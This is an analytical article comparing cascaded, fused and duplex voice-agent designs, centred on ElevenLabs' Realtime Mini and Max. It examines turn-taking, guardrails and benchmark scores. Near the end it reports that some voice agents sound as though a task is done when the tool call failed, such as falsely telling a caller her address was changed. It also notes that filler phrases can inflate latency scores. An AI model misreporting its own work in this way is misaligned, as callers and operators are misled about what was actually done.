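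Cascades can recover some of the tone. In the advanced design that *Cascaded vs Fused Models* describes, the language model writes both the words and directions for the voice, such as "reassuringly" or "with urgency". ElevenLabs calls this Expressive Mode, and according to its November release notes, the switch for it became available on Realtime agents. But the directions depend on what the language model can infer from text, so it can tell that a customer who says "This is the third time I've called" is angry but can't tell when "fine" is said icily.

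Some version of Scribe evidently labels emotion as well as transcribing words, because ElevenLabs' release notes for Scribe v3 include a fix for live transcripts that contained emotion labels such as "neutral". A cascade could pass these labels to the language model, but ElevenLabs doesn't say whether Realtime does this.

A cascade can also bypass the transcript and use the audio itself for a particular task. LiveKit's *Solving end of turn detection* describes a model that takes the caller's audio directly and uses both words and intonation to judge whether she has finished speaking. The language model that writes the reply can still work from plain text.

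### What a business gains from the text

When an agent built on a cascade reports on the wrong parcel, someone can trace the error by comparing the recording, the transcript and the tool call. If the caller said "4470" and the transcript has "4417", speech to text failed. If the transcript is right but the tool call contains another number, the language model failed. Kim presents this as a practical advantage of Realtime, and it is a substantial one, because the two faults need different repairs. Rewriting the agent's instructions won't fix transcription errors caused by a bad phone line.

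Because the reply is written as text first, the business can also check it before the caller hears anything. A guardrail is an automatic check on what an agent receives or is about to say. If the shop doesn't allow its agent to promise refunds and the language model writes "I'll refund you today," a guardrail can catch that sentence while it is still text. ElevenLabs' release notes distinguish "blocking" from "streaming" guardrails. Going by the names, a blocking guardrail holds the reply until the check is complete, while a streaming one checks as the reply goes out. Blocking delays the reply, but with streaming the caller might hear part of a forbidden promise. Neither kind can catch a fault that arises when the text is turned into speech, such as an apology spoken in a sarcastic tone.

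Removing personal data works on the same principle. Software can find a card number in a transcript and replace it with a label, which is much harder to do with raw sound. ElevenLabs' live speech to text can send a redacted version after each finished stretch of transcript, but the message also contains the original text, so the customer's software still has to handle that text safely. The recording contains the personal data too. ElevenLabs says it removes the sensitive parts from the audio it delivers after the call if redaction of the conversation history is on and audio recording is off.

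The agent needs the real order number to look up the parcel, so redaction mostly protects the data kept after the conversation. Kim describes these protections as features that ElevenAgents applies to a Realtime agent, so a developer who connects through the separate Realtime API may not get them.

### One network for the whole conversation

A fused model turns the caller's speech into numbers that its network can process, and it generates speech from the same network. It doesn't have to work from a transcript, which can lose her tone. If she is worried about a parcel of medicine and asks in a shaky voice where it is, the model has the sound of her voice to draw on when it chooses its words and manner. *Building real-time voice assistants with Amazon Nova Sonic compared to cascading architectures*, an Amazon article reposted by HKU SPACE, says that Nova Sonic, Amazon's own fused model, adapts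 to the way people speak as well as to their words. The article lists added delay and the spread of errors among the weaknesses of cascades.

Fused models avoid the handoffs between separate models, but they still have other delays. A model that takes turns has to determine that the caller has finished, and reasoning takes time in any design. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* describes OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 as a model that takes in audio, reasons and produces audio in one process. GPT-Realtime-2 uses low reasoning effort by default to keep the delay short. A lookup in the shop's order system takes as long for a fused model as for a cascade.

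Errors also spread differently in a fused model, which doesn't have to settle on "seventeen" or "seventy" at a handoff. An earlier mention of the number can therefore still affect the tool call. If the model gets the number wrong anyway, there is no intermediate transcript to show where the error occurred. Developers can get a transcript from a separate model, and OpenAI's *Realtime* documentation lists transcription models for this purpose. But because a different model produces it, that transcript could correctly read "4470" even though the fused model acted on "4417".

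In *Cascaded vs Fused Models*, ElevenLabs, which sells cascaded systems, admits that fused models lead on natural delivery. Its main objections are that fused models reason less well, offer few places for guardrails and can't easily take a better language model when one comes out. The claim about reasoning already looks too strong, because GPT-Realtime-2 tied for third place on Big Bench Audio, a test of spoken reasoning, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. The points about guardrails and replaceable parts are stronger because they follow from the design.

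Sources outside ElevenLabs also support cascades. *ChipChat* (2025), a paper from Apple, reports that cascades still outperformed end-to-end systems at understanding language, and that their main drawback was the delay from running one stage after another. The cascade it describes streams data through every stage and began replying in under a second on a desktop Mac. Hamming's *Are Speech-to-Speech Models Ready to Replace Cascade Models?*, based on an interview with a co-founder of the voice model company Ultravox, says that most voice agents in commercial use are still cascades, partly because engineers know how to debug them.

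Some systems fall between the two. A hybrid can feed features of the caller's voice straight into the language model and keep a separate text-to-speech model for the reply. ElevenLabs suggests this for pronunciation lessons, where a clean transcript would hide the mistakes the teacher needs to correct. The business can still read the text of the reply, but not a transcript of what the language model received. OpenAI's newer GPT-Live compromises differently. In its migration guide, OpenAI tells developers to divide their existing instructions between the voice model and a backend agent that does the work. A voice model that sounds pleasant but has modest reasoning could then pass hard questions to a stronger model.

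### Listening while speaking

Most fused models still take turns, but a duplex model doesn't have to, because it processes the caller's audio continuously, even while producing its own.

Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, shows how this can work. Every 80 milliseconds, the network takes in the latest piece of the caller's audio and generates a piece of its own, which may be silence. If the caller interrupts with "no, the other one", the network receives those words while it is still talking and can generate silence next. No separate component has to detect when the caller's turn has ended, which removes that step from the delay budget. Overlapping speech also stays in the model's input instead of being merged into a single line of text.

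The duplex design is the most natural of these for casual conversation, but it is riskier for tasks like changing an address or disputing a bill. ElevenLabs warns that crosstalk causes unpredictable errors in duplex models, that longer conversations become unstable, and that guardrails are very hard to enforce. It gives no test results for these claims, though the one about guardrails makes sense, because a model that is always ready to speak leaves little time for a check. A duplex model can still produce readable text. Moshi generates the text of its own speech as it goes, so a developer can see what it is saying, but this text is not a separate stage where a guardrail could easily hold back a reply.

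### Has tuning removed the trade-off?

Kim says cascades used to be at a disadvantage because every handoff added delay and nobody had tuned the components to work together. According to Kim, ElevenLabs has removed the trade-off between a natural conversation and a reliable one by tuning Realtime "end to end".

"Tuned end to end" could mean two things. Engineers might adjust how long the system waits after a pause, how much text the voice needs before it starts, and what instructions the language model receives, then test complete conversations and keep the best settings. Or they might train the models themselves on the results of whole conversations. This training is harder in a cascade because the usual method passes small corrections backwards through a network, and those corrections can't pass directly through a choice between written words. Engineers would need a workaround, such as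 scoring the finished conversation and rewarding the choices that led to a good score.

Kim's description fits the modest version better, because the post refers to tuning that customers used to do themselves, and customers were not retraining Scribe. ElevenLabs doesn't say which version it means. It hasn't disclosed the training data, method or settings, or published a comparison of the same components before and after tuning.

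Part of the claim is plausible. ElevenLabs makes its own speech models and runs them together, so sound and text don't travel between different companies' servers at each handoff. Staniszewski and Dabkowski also say their teams optimised v4 Turbo and ElevenAgents as one system. Realtime's measured response times are short, and *ChipChat* shows that another team made a cascade fast by redesigning how its stages work together.

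Cascades have a third disadvantage that Kim doesn't list, which is that they lose the caller's tone. *Cascaded vs Fused Models* calls this the longstanding criticism of cascades. Faster handoffs don't fix it. If a furious caller says "Great, thanks" and the language model receives only the words, adjusting the pauses won't restore the anger in her voice.

A customer could run part of the missing comparison by building an ordinary ElevenAgents agent from Scribe v3 Live, a strong language model and v4 Turbo, leaving the other settings at their defaults, and putting the same calls through it and Max. If Max did clearly better, the reason could be tuning or a better language model. Nobody outside ElevenLabs can separate the two as long as the company keeps the components secret.

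## Pauses, interruptions and turn-taking

People usually answer each other within a few tenths of a second, but they often pause longer than that mid-sentence. A voice agent will keep interrupting if it treats every silence as the end of a turn, but it will seem slow if it always waits a little longer. Kim's list of the small judgment calls that make an agent feel natural includes how long to wait after a pause and how to recover from an interruption.

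### A pause in a phone number

The simplest way to tell when a speaker's turn has ended is voice activity detection, which OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* describes as detecting when a user starts and stops speaking. It doesn't need to recognise any words. Once the silence after speech reaches a set length, the system treats the turn as finished.

Suppose the shop's agent asks the woman with the missing parcel for her phone number, 07700 900123. She says "oh seven seven double-oh", pauses for 0.8 seconds to check her screen, says "nine hundred", pauses for 0.4 seconds, and finishes with "one two three".

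With a threshold of 0.5 seconds, the agent takes over after five digits. It may ask her to repeat the number, or make a tool call with half of it, and by then she has probably started on "nine hundred", so they talk over each other. With a threshold of one second, she can finish the number, but the agent also waits a full second after everything else she says, even "yes". Over a call with 20 turns, that is 20 seconds of waiting instead of 10. The one-second threshold still fails if she has to fetch the phone from another room.

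No single silence threshold works well for detecting the end of a turn, because pauses within a turn can last longer than callers will wait for a reply. Both Realtime models start to reply in about 0.6 seconds on average, so they can't be waiting a full second after every turn.

ElevenLabs' live transcription used to treat any silence threshold below 0.5 seconds as 0.5. According to the release notes, ElevenLabs has lowered the minimum to about 0.19 seconds. A setting that short would cut the caller off at both of her pauses, unless the system could tell in some other way that she hadn't finished.

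### Detectors that use words and intonation

A person writing down the number would know there was more to come, because a British mobile number has eleven digits and she had given five. Her voice would help too, since pitch often stays level or rises in the middle of a list and falls at the end. A detector can learn both cues from recorded conversations and use them to estimate the probability that a turn is over. The system can then adjust how long it waits.

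Suppose the agent waits 0.2 seconds when the probability is at least 0.9 and 1.5 seconds otherwise. After "double-oh" the probability is 0.1, so the agent doesn't interrupt her 0.8-second pause. After "one two three" it is 0.95, so the agent can reply after 0.2 seconds, which is sooner than with either fixed threshold.

This works less well when the words are complete but the speaker isn't finished. "I'd like to change my delivery address" could be the whole request, or she could be about to add "but only for this order". *TurnBench* (2026), a test of turn-taking in several kinds of conversation, points out that researchers often treat ends of turns, interruptions and backchannels as separate tasks, although the cues for them overlap in the same stretch of speech. (A backchannel is a short sound such as "mm-hm" that shows attention without claiming the turn.)

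ElevenLabs has built several detectors of this kind. Scribe v3 Live, its newest live transcription model, can close a segment when it predicts that the speaker has finished, instead of at the first pause. It also keeps the silence rule, and sends the estimated probability that the speaker has finished with its partial transcripts. ElevenLabs lists its own turn-taking model among the four core components of ElevenAgents. *Interaction models for natural human AI communication* describes a turn-taking model that came with Eleven v3 Conversational, a text-to-speech model, in February 2026. A related feature began drafting the reply while the user was silent. ElevenLabs doesn't say which of these detectors Realtime uses, if any.

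### When the caller interrupts

The agent has found the parcel and says, "Your parcel left the warehouse this morning. If you're out, the courier will leave it with your neighbour." After "this morning", the caller says, "No, wait."

The agent first has to detect the user's speech while its own reply is playing. If the user is using a loudspeaker, the microphone also picks up the agent's voice, and without echo cancellation the agent can interrupt itself. Pydantic's *Turns and interruptions*, a guide to building agents with its software, warns that an echo or a click from the microphone can cancel an agent's greeting before the user has heard it.

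The system then has to decide whether the sound is an interruption. "No, wait" is one, but "mm-hm", a slammed door or someone talking in the background is not. An agent that stops for every sound will rarely finish a sentence, but one that listens longer before deciding will keep talking over the user when they do interrupt. The words alone don't always show which it is. "Yeah" in the middle of an explanation is a backchannel, a sign that the user is following, but after "Is that the right address?" it is an answer.

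LiveKit's *Adaptive interruption handling* reports test results for a model that makes this decision. After half a second of overlapping speech, the model caught every real interruption, and 86% of the sounds it classed as interruptions were real ones. It also rejected 51% of the interruptions that voice activity detection alone would have triggered, and it needed a median of 216 milliseconds of audio before triggering. These are a vendor's results on its own data, but they suggest that voice activity detection alone causes many needless stops.

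Once the system decides to stop speaking, it has to cancel the reply on the server and discard the audio waiting on the user's device. Speech models generate audio several times faster than it plays, so by the time the user interrupts, the server has usually finished the whole reply and sent some or all of it to the device. According to Pydantic, Eleven Realtime sends a signal when the user's speech begins, which software on the device can use to discard the unheard audio. Stopping the voice doesn't undo tool calls the agent has already completed, such as changing a delivery date.

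Finally, the system should record how much of the reply she heard. At 24,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample, one second of sound takes up 48,000 bytes. If her device has played 134,400 bytes, she has heard 2.8 seconds. At 150 words a minute, that is seven words, so the record should end at "this morning". If it contains the whole reply, the language model will respond as if she had heard about the neighbour, and may not mention it again.

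Pydantic's software cuts the record at the last piece of audio the device finished playing. The record can therefore omit a piece the user partly heard, but it never includes more than the user heard. Most providers don't report which words the user heard, but Pydantic says ElevenLabs does, so the transcript itself can be shortened to match.

### What customers can still change

Realtime customers can adjust much of this timing, though the product is meant to make this unnecessary. *Conversation flow*, ElevenLabs' documentation page for these settings, says they also apply to agents that use a Realtime model.

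- Turn eagerness has three modes, Eager, Normal and Patient. ElevenLabs recommends Patient for phone numbers and addresses, and an agent can switch modes during a call. The shop could use Patient for that one question and go back to Normal afterwards.
- "Take turn after silence" sets how long the agent waits before it prompts a user who says nothing, from 1 to 30 seconds.
- A soft timeout plays a filler such as "Let me think..." when the language model is slow. It is off by default, and ElevenLabs suggests starting at 3 seconds.
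- The business can turn interruptions off, for example during a legal notice.
- Noisy environment detection listens for a second voice near the user and asks the user, once, to move somewhere quieter. Traffic and animals don't trigger it. Only enterprise customers can use it.

ElevenLabs doesn't say how many seconds Eager or Patient adds or removes, so a customer has to find out by testing.

Realtime doesn't let customers choose its components, so a company that wanted a particular transcriber with its own silence threshold would presumably have to build an ordinary agent.

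In the separate Realtime API, a programmer can supply turn-detection settings or have the software mark the end of each turn, as a push-to-talk button does. Another option stops a user's speech from interrupting the reply, but it apparently had no effect until ElevenLabs fixed it in November.

### How Full-Duplex-Bench works

ElevenLabs cites results from Full-Duplex-Bench, a set of tests for spoken conversation, as evidence that Realtime handles pauses, interruptions and turn-taking well. The first version, introduced in *Full-Duplex-Bench* (Lin et al., 2025), plays recorded or synthetic speech to a model and checks when the model speaks.

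The test's four tasks check whether the model stays quiet when the user pauses, replies when the user finishes, responds when the user interrupts, and avoids taking over where a listener would only say "mm-hm" (a backchannel). The main measure is the turn-over rate, the share of clips in which the model takes the turn. A low rate is good for pauses and a high rate is good for finished turns, so a model that never spoke would get a perfect score on pauses and zero on finished turns. For backchannels, the test also measures how often the model makes them and how closely their timing matches that of human listeners.

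*An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), which describes a new duplex model, used 353 clips for pauses (216 recorded and 137 synthetic), 119 for finished turns, 200 for interruptions and 55 for backchannels. If a model speaks during 18 of the 353 pauses, its turn-over rate is about 5%, and it handles the other 95% correctly. The real voices come from the CANDOR and ICC collections, according to the web page *Request access to the Full-Duplex-Bench v1.0 model outputs*.

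*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin et al., 2025) tests how models handle speech that overlaps with their own. The overlap can be the user interrupting, the user saying "mm-hm", somebody else talking to the user, or a background voice. The test records whether the model responds to the new speech or continues what it was saying, how quickly it stops, and how quickly it starts a new reply.

Version 2 uses OpenAI's GPT-Realtime as an automated examiner in longer conversations. *Instruct-FD* (2026) objects that this makes results harder to reproduce and limits the test to what the examiner can do. Version 3, cited in *DuplexAct* (2026), tests tool use when people hesitate and make false starts, as they do in real speech. This is closer to the calls that ElevenLabs recommends Max for.

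*A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) notes that the original design tests only a single turn, uses mostly English, and relies on a fixed set of clips. It also warns that an unrelated series of tests has a similar name, FD-Bench. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) is a multilingual, multi-turn alternative. Eleven Realtime supports more than 90 languages, and good timing in English may not carry over to all of them. Japanese listeners, for example, use backchannels much more often than English speakers do.

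### The scores for Mini and Max

Artificial Analysis, the independent tester, ran only part of each version. Its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* lists the pause and turn-taking tests from version 1 and the interruption and backchannel tests from version 1.5. Each test measures the percentage of clips that a model handles correctly.

Artificial Analysis combines the four parts into a single percentage, but its description of the test gives no formula. The choice of formula can change the score. Suppose a model scores 99% on 300 pause clips, 98% on 100 finished turns, 96% on 200 interruptions and 86% on 100 backchannels. The plain average of the four percentages is 94.8%, but counting all 700 clips equally gives 96.1%.

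The table uses scores from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* in November 2026. "Minimal" and "High" are levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Design | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-1 (Sol, low) | Voice model with a separate backend agent | 97.3% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (Minimal) | Fused | 96.1% |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Mini | Cascade | 95.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (High) | Fused | 95.3% |
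| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | Cascade | 94.1% |
| PersonaPlex | Duplex | 91.0% |
| Raon SpeechChat | Duplex | 86.2% |
| Moshi | Duplex | 61.0% |

StepAudio 3 Realtime leads with 98.9%, followed by Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus with 98.4%. Mini ranks eighth and Max sixteenth out of 37 models. Kim's claim that both score in the same range as fused models is therefore correct. This is a good result for a design that people used to dismiss as slow and clumsy.

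But 23 of the 37 models score above 90%, and OpenAI's small GPT Realtime Mini from October 2025 is a tenth of a point behind ElevenLabs' Mini. If the test had 700 clips, a score near 95% would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way from chance alone, so the 1.7-point gap between Mini and Max is a poor reason to choose Mini.

More reasoning doesn't seem to help with timing. Mini scores slightly higher than Max, and GPT-Realtime-2 scores slightly higher at its lowest reasoning effort than at its highest. The duplex models in the table score lower than the cascades, but Moshi's lower score may be due more to its age than to its design.

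In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted this test as a third of its overall index for speech-to-speech models. The current index leaves it out, perhaps because so many models now score near the top.

### What recorded clips miss

A model can take its turn correctly but reply far too slowly. *D2* (2026), which compares several duplex models on Full-Duplex-Bench, reports that BayLing-Duplex replied after 85.7% of finished turns, with a delay of 5.57 seconds. Artificial Analysis says that its turn-taking score reflects prompt replies, but it gives no time limit. StepAudio 3 Realtime, which leads on that score, takes 8.83 seconds to start speaking in Artificial Analysis's separate speed test. Mini and Max are much faster, so the turn-taking percentage alone understates how well they perform.

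Artificial Analysis also leaves out some of the hardest parts of a real call. Version 1.5 includes tests with a third person talking to the user and with a voice in the background, but Artificial Analysis uses neither. Its backchannel test checks whether a model keeps talking when the user says "mm-hm", but not whether the model says "mm-hm" itself while the user tells a long story. Responding mid-story is harder for a system that waits for the end of a turn before it replies.

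A recording also can't react to the agent. When an agent cuts in halfway through a phone number, a real caller may stop, start again from the first digit, or say "let me finish". The agent then has to work out which digits to keep. A recording keeps playing, so the test counts one mistake, however badly the rest of the call would have gone.

*TurnBench* raises the more basic objection that existing duplex benchmarks each define backchannels and interruptions in their own way, without a basis in the linguistic study of conversation. The same "yeah" can therefore count as an interruption in one test but not in another.

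A shop could learn more from 50 of its own calls, with callers who read out order numbers, hesitate and talk to other people in the room. It should count how often the agent interrupts and measure how long it takes to reply after the caller finishes, then repeat the calls in Patient mode.

### The Interaction Engine

Interaction Engine, which ElevenLabs previewed on 11 November 2026, combines turn-taking and interruption handling with the choice of language model, according to Murphy. For example, a cheap model might identify what the caller wants, and a stronger one might take over if the caller disputes a refund.

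Businesses can already do some of this by hand. ElevenAgents workflows, which set out the steps of a call, can switch to another language model at a chosen point. Interaction Engine would make the choice automatically, so its value depends on how well it detects difficult requests. If it switches too late, the cheap model may already have given the caller a wrong answer.

ElevenLabs has not said that Interaction Engine and Eleven Realtime are connected. Both manage turn-taking, and neither lets customers choose the language model. ElevenLabs could build the engine into a later Realtime model, but CIOL, an Indian technology news site, lists Realtime separately, among the company's recent releases. The scores for Mini and Max therefore don't measure how well the engine works. CIOL also reports that ElevenLabs has disclosed no independent benchmarks showing how much money the engine saves or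 whether it resolves more customers' problems.

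## Tests of reasoning, speed, tool use and preference

Most of the public test results for Mini and Max come from Artificial Analysis, which also ran the Full-Duplex-Bench tests. It measured how well the two models reason, how soon they start to speak, how often they complete a task, and whether people like talking to them. It calls the models it tests "native audio" models, but the term only means that they take in and produce audio, so a cascade like Realtime qualifies.

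### A thousand spoken puzzles

In Big Bench Audio, a model hears 1,000 recorded questions and answers them aloud. According to Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024), the questions come from Big Bench Hard, a set of written puzzles for language models. Artificial Analysis took 250 questions from each of four categories, generated the recordings with 23 synthetic voices, and checked transcripts of the recordings to catch misreadings.

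- *Navigate* asks whether a walker ends up at the starting point. For "Take 10 steps. Turn around. Take 4 steps. Take 6 steps. Turn around", the answer is yes, because the walker takes ten steps out and ten back.
- *Object counting* asks for a total. Three blackberries, two strawberries, an apple, three oranges and one each of five other fruits make 14.
- *Web of lies* is a chain of accusations. Leda tells the truth and Alexis calls Leda a liar, so Alexis is lying, and so on down to the last person in the chain.
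- *Formal fallacies* asks whether a conclusion follows from what the speaker has just stated.

In the original procedure, software transcribes the spoken reply, and a language model compares it with the official answer, ignoring irrelevant remarks. Voice quality doesn't affect the score. Since March 2026, Artificial Analysis has counted unanswered questions as wrong. Questions in every category except object counting have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed at random on those and got every count wrong would score about 37.5%.

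Kim reports 98.8% for Max and 75.9% for Mini, which means Max missed 12 questions and Mini missed 241. In late November, Mini ranked 25th of the 43 models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Max and Mini are about as far apart as GPT-Realtime-2 at its highest reasoning effort (96.6%) and at its lowest (71.8%). Mini may be answering without reasoning first.

This test suits cascades. When Artificial Analysis introduced it, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 92% right in writing, but the version of GPT-4o that listened and spoke got only 66%. A cascade that put GPT-4o between speech to text and text to speech did almost as well as GPT-4o in writing. Everything a model needs to answer is in the words, which are easy to transcribe from clear synthetic voices, and the speaker's tone, which a cascade loses, doesn't affect the answer. Max's 98.8% is good evidence that it contains a strong language model, but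 weak evidence of how it would cope with a furious customer on a bad line.

### A lead of three questions

At launch, Journal du Net reported that Max had beaten Grok Voice 3.0, which scored 98.5%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, which scored 97.7%. On the 1,000-question test, that is a lead of three questions over Grok and 11 over Gemini.

A different thousand puzzles of the same kind would have produced slightly different scores. The usual estimate of this variation, for a model that gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, is

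standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This gives standard errors of 0.34 percentage points for Max and 0.38 for Grok. The standard error of the difference is √(0.34² + 0.38²), or about 0.5 points, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 1 point, well above the 0.3-point lead.

Both models answered the same questions, but the formula treats their scores as if they came from separate sets. Using the same questions could make a small lead more meaningful, but not enough to establish Max's lead over Grok. In the best case for Max, Grok missed the same 12 questions plus three more. If the two models were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same model one time in four. Max's lead over Gemini could be real, because in the best case all 11 disagreements would favour Max, and a split that one-sided would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. But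 the published percentages don't show which questions each model missed.

By late November, newer results had put five models above Max: Ming-3.0-audio-flash (99.8%), StepAudio 3 Realtime (99.7%), Phonic 1.1 (99.5%), Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus (99.2%) and Phonic 1 (98.9%). Ten models now score above 97.5%, close to the maximum, so the test can no longer do much to rank the best models.

### How soon the reply begins

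Artificial Analysis defines time to first audio as the average number of seconds a model needs to generate its first piece of audio, and measures it on the Big Bench Audio questions. It doesn't say exactly when timing starts, but this must be near the end of the question, because some questions take more than 20 seconds to read aloud. It also doesn't say whether the model has to detect the end of the question itself. If the test software signals the end, the result leaves out the delay that detecting it would add in a real call.

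The November leaderboard matches Kim's averages of 0.57 seconds for Max and 0.62 for Mini, not the 0.47 and 0.50 that Journal du Net reported at launch. No source explains the difference. Journal du Net's other results for Mini and Max match Kim's, and its times for Grok Voice 3.0 and GPT-Realtime-2 match the leaderboard. Only the two ElevenLabs times differ, which makes a simple misprint unlikely. ElevenLabs updated Kim's post on 29 October, so Artificial Analysis may have retested the models after launch and ElevenLabs may then have replaced the old figures.

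Artificial Analysis' listed times change. In May, *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* gave 2.33 seconds for GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort, and the leaderboard now lists 1.14 seconds. For Max and Mini, 0.57 and 0.62 seconds are the figures to use because Artificial Analysis itself currently publishes them. Max would be the third-fastest model on the list with either of its two times.

A bigger problem is that a filler phrase such as "Let me think" counts as the start of a reply, since Artificial Analysis has no published rule against it. Such a phrase can improve a model's measured speed without lowering its accuracy, because the judge ignores irrelevant remarks. Artificial Analysis doesn't report how long a model takes to reach the actual answer.

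Suppose model A says "Let me work that out" after 0.6 seconds and gives its answer after 4 seconds, while model B stays silent for 1.5 seconds and then answers. A's time to first audio is 0.9 seconds shorter, but a caller gets the answer from B 2.5 seconds sooner.

Max may work like model A if the "Realtime Max opener" in ElevenLabs' release notes is a phrase of this kind. GPT-Realtime-2 can also open with phrases like "let me check that", so the times of Max's rivals may have the same problem. Even so, 0.57 seconds shouldn't be read as the time Max takes to solve a puzzle.

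LiveKit's *Benchmarks* uses a stricter measure for the language models inside voice agents. It records the time to the first complete sentence, because a model that opens with a short fragment may take much longer to produce a whole sentence. "Let me check that for you." would still count as an answer under this measure. A customer could learn more in ten minutes by asking Max to count fruit, recording the calls, and noting when it says the number.

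The average also doesn't show how slow the slowest replies are. If nine replies start after 0.4 seconds and one starts after 2.1 seconds, the average is 0.57 seconds, but the caller who waited 2.1 seconds may already have asked whether anyone is there.

### Faster or more accurate, but not both

Kim claims that no model on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard is both faster and more accurate than Max. The table lists every model that was faster or more accurate than Max in late November, according to Artificial Analysis.

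| Model | Big Bench Audio | Time to first audio |
|---|---|---|
| Ming-3.0-audio-flash | 99.8% | 1.12 s |
| StepAudio 3 Realtime | 99.7% | 8.83 s |
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 99.5% | 0.80 s |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 99.2% | 1.54 s |
| Phonic 1 (High) | 98.9% | 0.61 s |
| **Eleven Realtime v1 Max** | **98.8%** | **0.57 s** |
| Deepslate Opal | 85.0% | 0.44 s |
| Raon SpeechChat | 57.5% | 0.04 s |

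The five models above Max in the table are more accurate but slower, and the two below it are faster but less accurate. The claim still holds, but only narrowly, because Phonic 1 got one more question right than Max and started just 0.04 seconds later. The two published times for Max differ by 0.10 seconds, so another round of measurements could easily put Phonic 1 ahead on both accuracy and speed.

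Kim describes this result with the term "Pareto frontier", the set of options that no other option beats on every measure at once. Both Phonic models, Ming-3.0-audio-flash and Deepslate Opal are also on the frontier. So is Raon SpeechChat, which gets more than 40% of questions wrong but starts faster than any other model. Mini isn't on it, because Max, Phonic 1 and Deepslate Opal are each faster and more accurate.

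The claim also covers only two measures. Grok Voice 3.0 is slower than Max and scores slightly lower on the puzzles, but it completes more tasks, and people prefer talking to it. Artificial Analysis' overall index excludes speed and gives equal weight to spoken reasoning, human preference, tasks with human callers and tasks with simulated callers. Max ranks seventh of 21 models, with 77.3 points, and Mini ranks 17th, with 64.4. Phonic 1.1 leads with 89.1.

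### Blind calls to an imaginary dentist

The preference ratings come from the Speech Agent Arena, which Artificial Analysis opened in August. According to *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), paid, screened participants each call two models whose identities are hidden, make the same request to both, and choose the conversation they preferred, with no option to declare a draw. Of the 35 scenarios, 15 require tool calls, such as ordering two pizzas for less than $45 including delivery. The other 20 require only information, such as a swimming pool's Sunday hours.

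Artificial Analysis keeps all but one of the scenarios private so that developers can't tune their models to them. Its *Speech Agent Arena Overview* describes the public one. The participant plays Joanne Mitchell, a new patient booking her first check-up at Brightwater Dental. She gives her member number and asks for Tuesday at 9:30. If that slot is taken, she accepts the earliest free morning, and she asks to hear the day and time read back. The model plays Alex, the receptionist, and has to find her record, check which appointments are free and book one, using a separate tool for each step.

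Artificial Analysis turns the participants' choices into Elo ratings, a system familiar from chess. It sets GPT-Realtime-1.5 at 1000 and finds the ratings for the other models that best fit the recorded choices. On the standard Elo scale, which Artificial Analysis also uses in its index formula, the expected share of comparisons that model A wins against model B is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

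where *R*_A and *R*_B are the two ratings. Kim reports 998 for Max and 988 for Mini. A lead of ten points gives *P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.025)), or about 51.4%. If 1,000 people tried both models, about 514 would prefer Max. It would take roughly 4,600 direct comparisons to distinguish a preference that slight from an even split.

Neither Kim nor the main leaderboard table gives margins of error for the two ratings. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* gives them for the models it covered in September, before Realtime came out. Most of those models had roughly 650 to 800 recorded samples and margins of 27 to 30 points either way. Two models with fewer than 200 samples had margins of about 40 points. The margins for Max and Mini are probably similar, so a ten-point lead is too small to be meaningful.

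Artificial Analysis's ratings have also changed since launch. Max rose from 990 in mid-November to 1000 by late November, while Mini slipped from 981 to 980. Max was then joint ninth of 24 models and Mini eleventh. The leader, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal reasoning setting, had 1092 points, so about 63% of people should prefer it to Max.

Speed doesn't explain why Max doesn't rank higher in the arena, because it has the shortest time to first audio of all 24 models there. Artificial Analysis found that people generally preferred faster models, along with voices that sounded natural and produced few odd noises. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its high setting ranks third even though it takes 2.99 seconds on the puzzles. Part of the reason may be that the puzzles need more reasoning than a question about a swimming pool, so its delay in an arena call could be much shorter.

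### When an agent only sounds finished

For the 15 scenarios with tool calls, Artificial Analysis also measures whether the voice model completed the task. One language model reads the transcript and excludes calls in which the participant strayed from the task or it's unclear what happened. Another checks the tool calls that should complete the task. Dates, times and quantities must match the participant's final request, but a plausible misspelling of a name is acceptable if the participant didn't spell it out. The voice model can recover from a failed attempt, but it fails if it books Joanne two appointments when she asked for one.

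Max completed 87.1% of these tasks and Mini 60.3%, which put them 12th and 22nd of the 24 models in late November. Grok Voice 3.0 led with 94.8%. Artificial Analysis uses the Wilson formula to calculate a 95% confidence interval for each rate. Judging by the September intervals, most models probably had about 270 eligible calls. With that many, Max's interval would run from about 83% to 91% and Mini's from about 54% to 66%.

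Max is therefore clearly better than Mini at these tasks, and even 60 calls each would have been enough to show it. It is much harder to separate Max from models with closer scores, such as GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort (89.8%) or GPT-Realtime-1.5 (85.1%). Kim sensibly recommends Max for work with many tool calls because of its lead over Mini. If a shop used Mini for refunds, four in ten callers might not get the refund they asked for.

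Many of those callers might still end the call satisfied. Mini fails three times as many tasks as Max, but their preference ratings are close. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal setting has the highest preference rating but completes only 74.6% of tasks. Artificial Analysis found that some conversations sound as though the model has done what the participant wanted even when the final tool call failed. If an agent tells the woman with the missing parcel that it has changed her delivery address when the change failed, she has no reason to doubt it until the parcel goes to the old address.

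ElevenLabs hasn't published a comparison between Realtime and an ordinary ElevenAgents agent, but the arena provides part of one. In September, ElevenLabs' default cascade completed 90.5% of tasks (interval 86.7% to 93.4%), about as many as Max and far more than Mini. Artificial Analysis' launch article lists the cascade's language model as GPT-4o Mini and its voice as Eleven v3, but its arena table lists Gemini 2.5 Flash and Eleven Flash v2. Both language models are small and fairly old, so Max's similar score is poor evidence that ElevenLabs' tuning has improved tool use.

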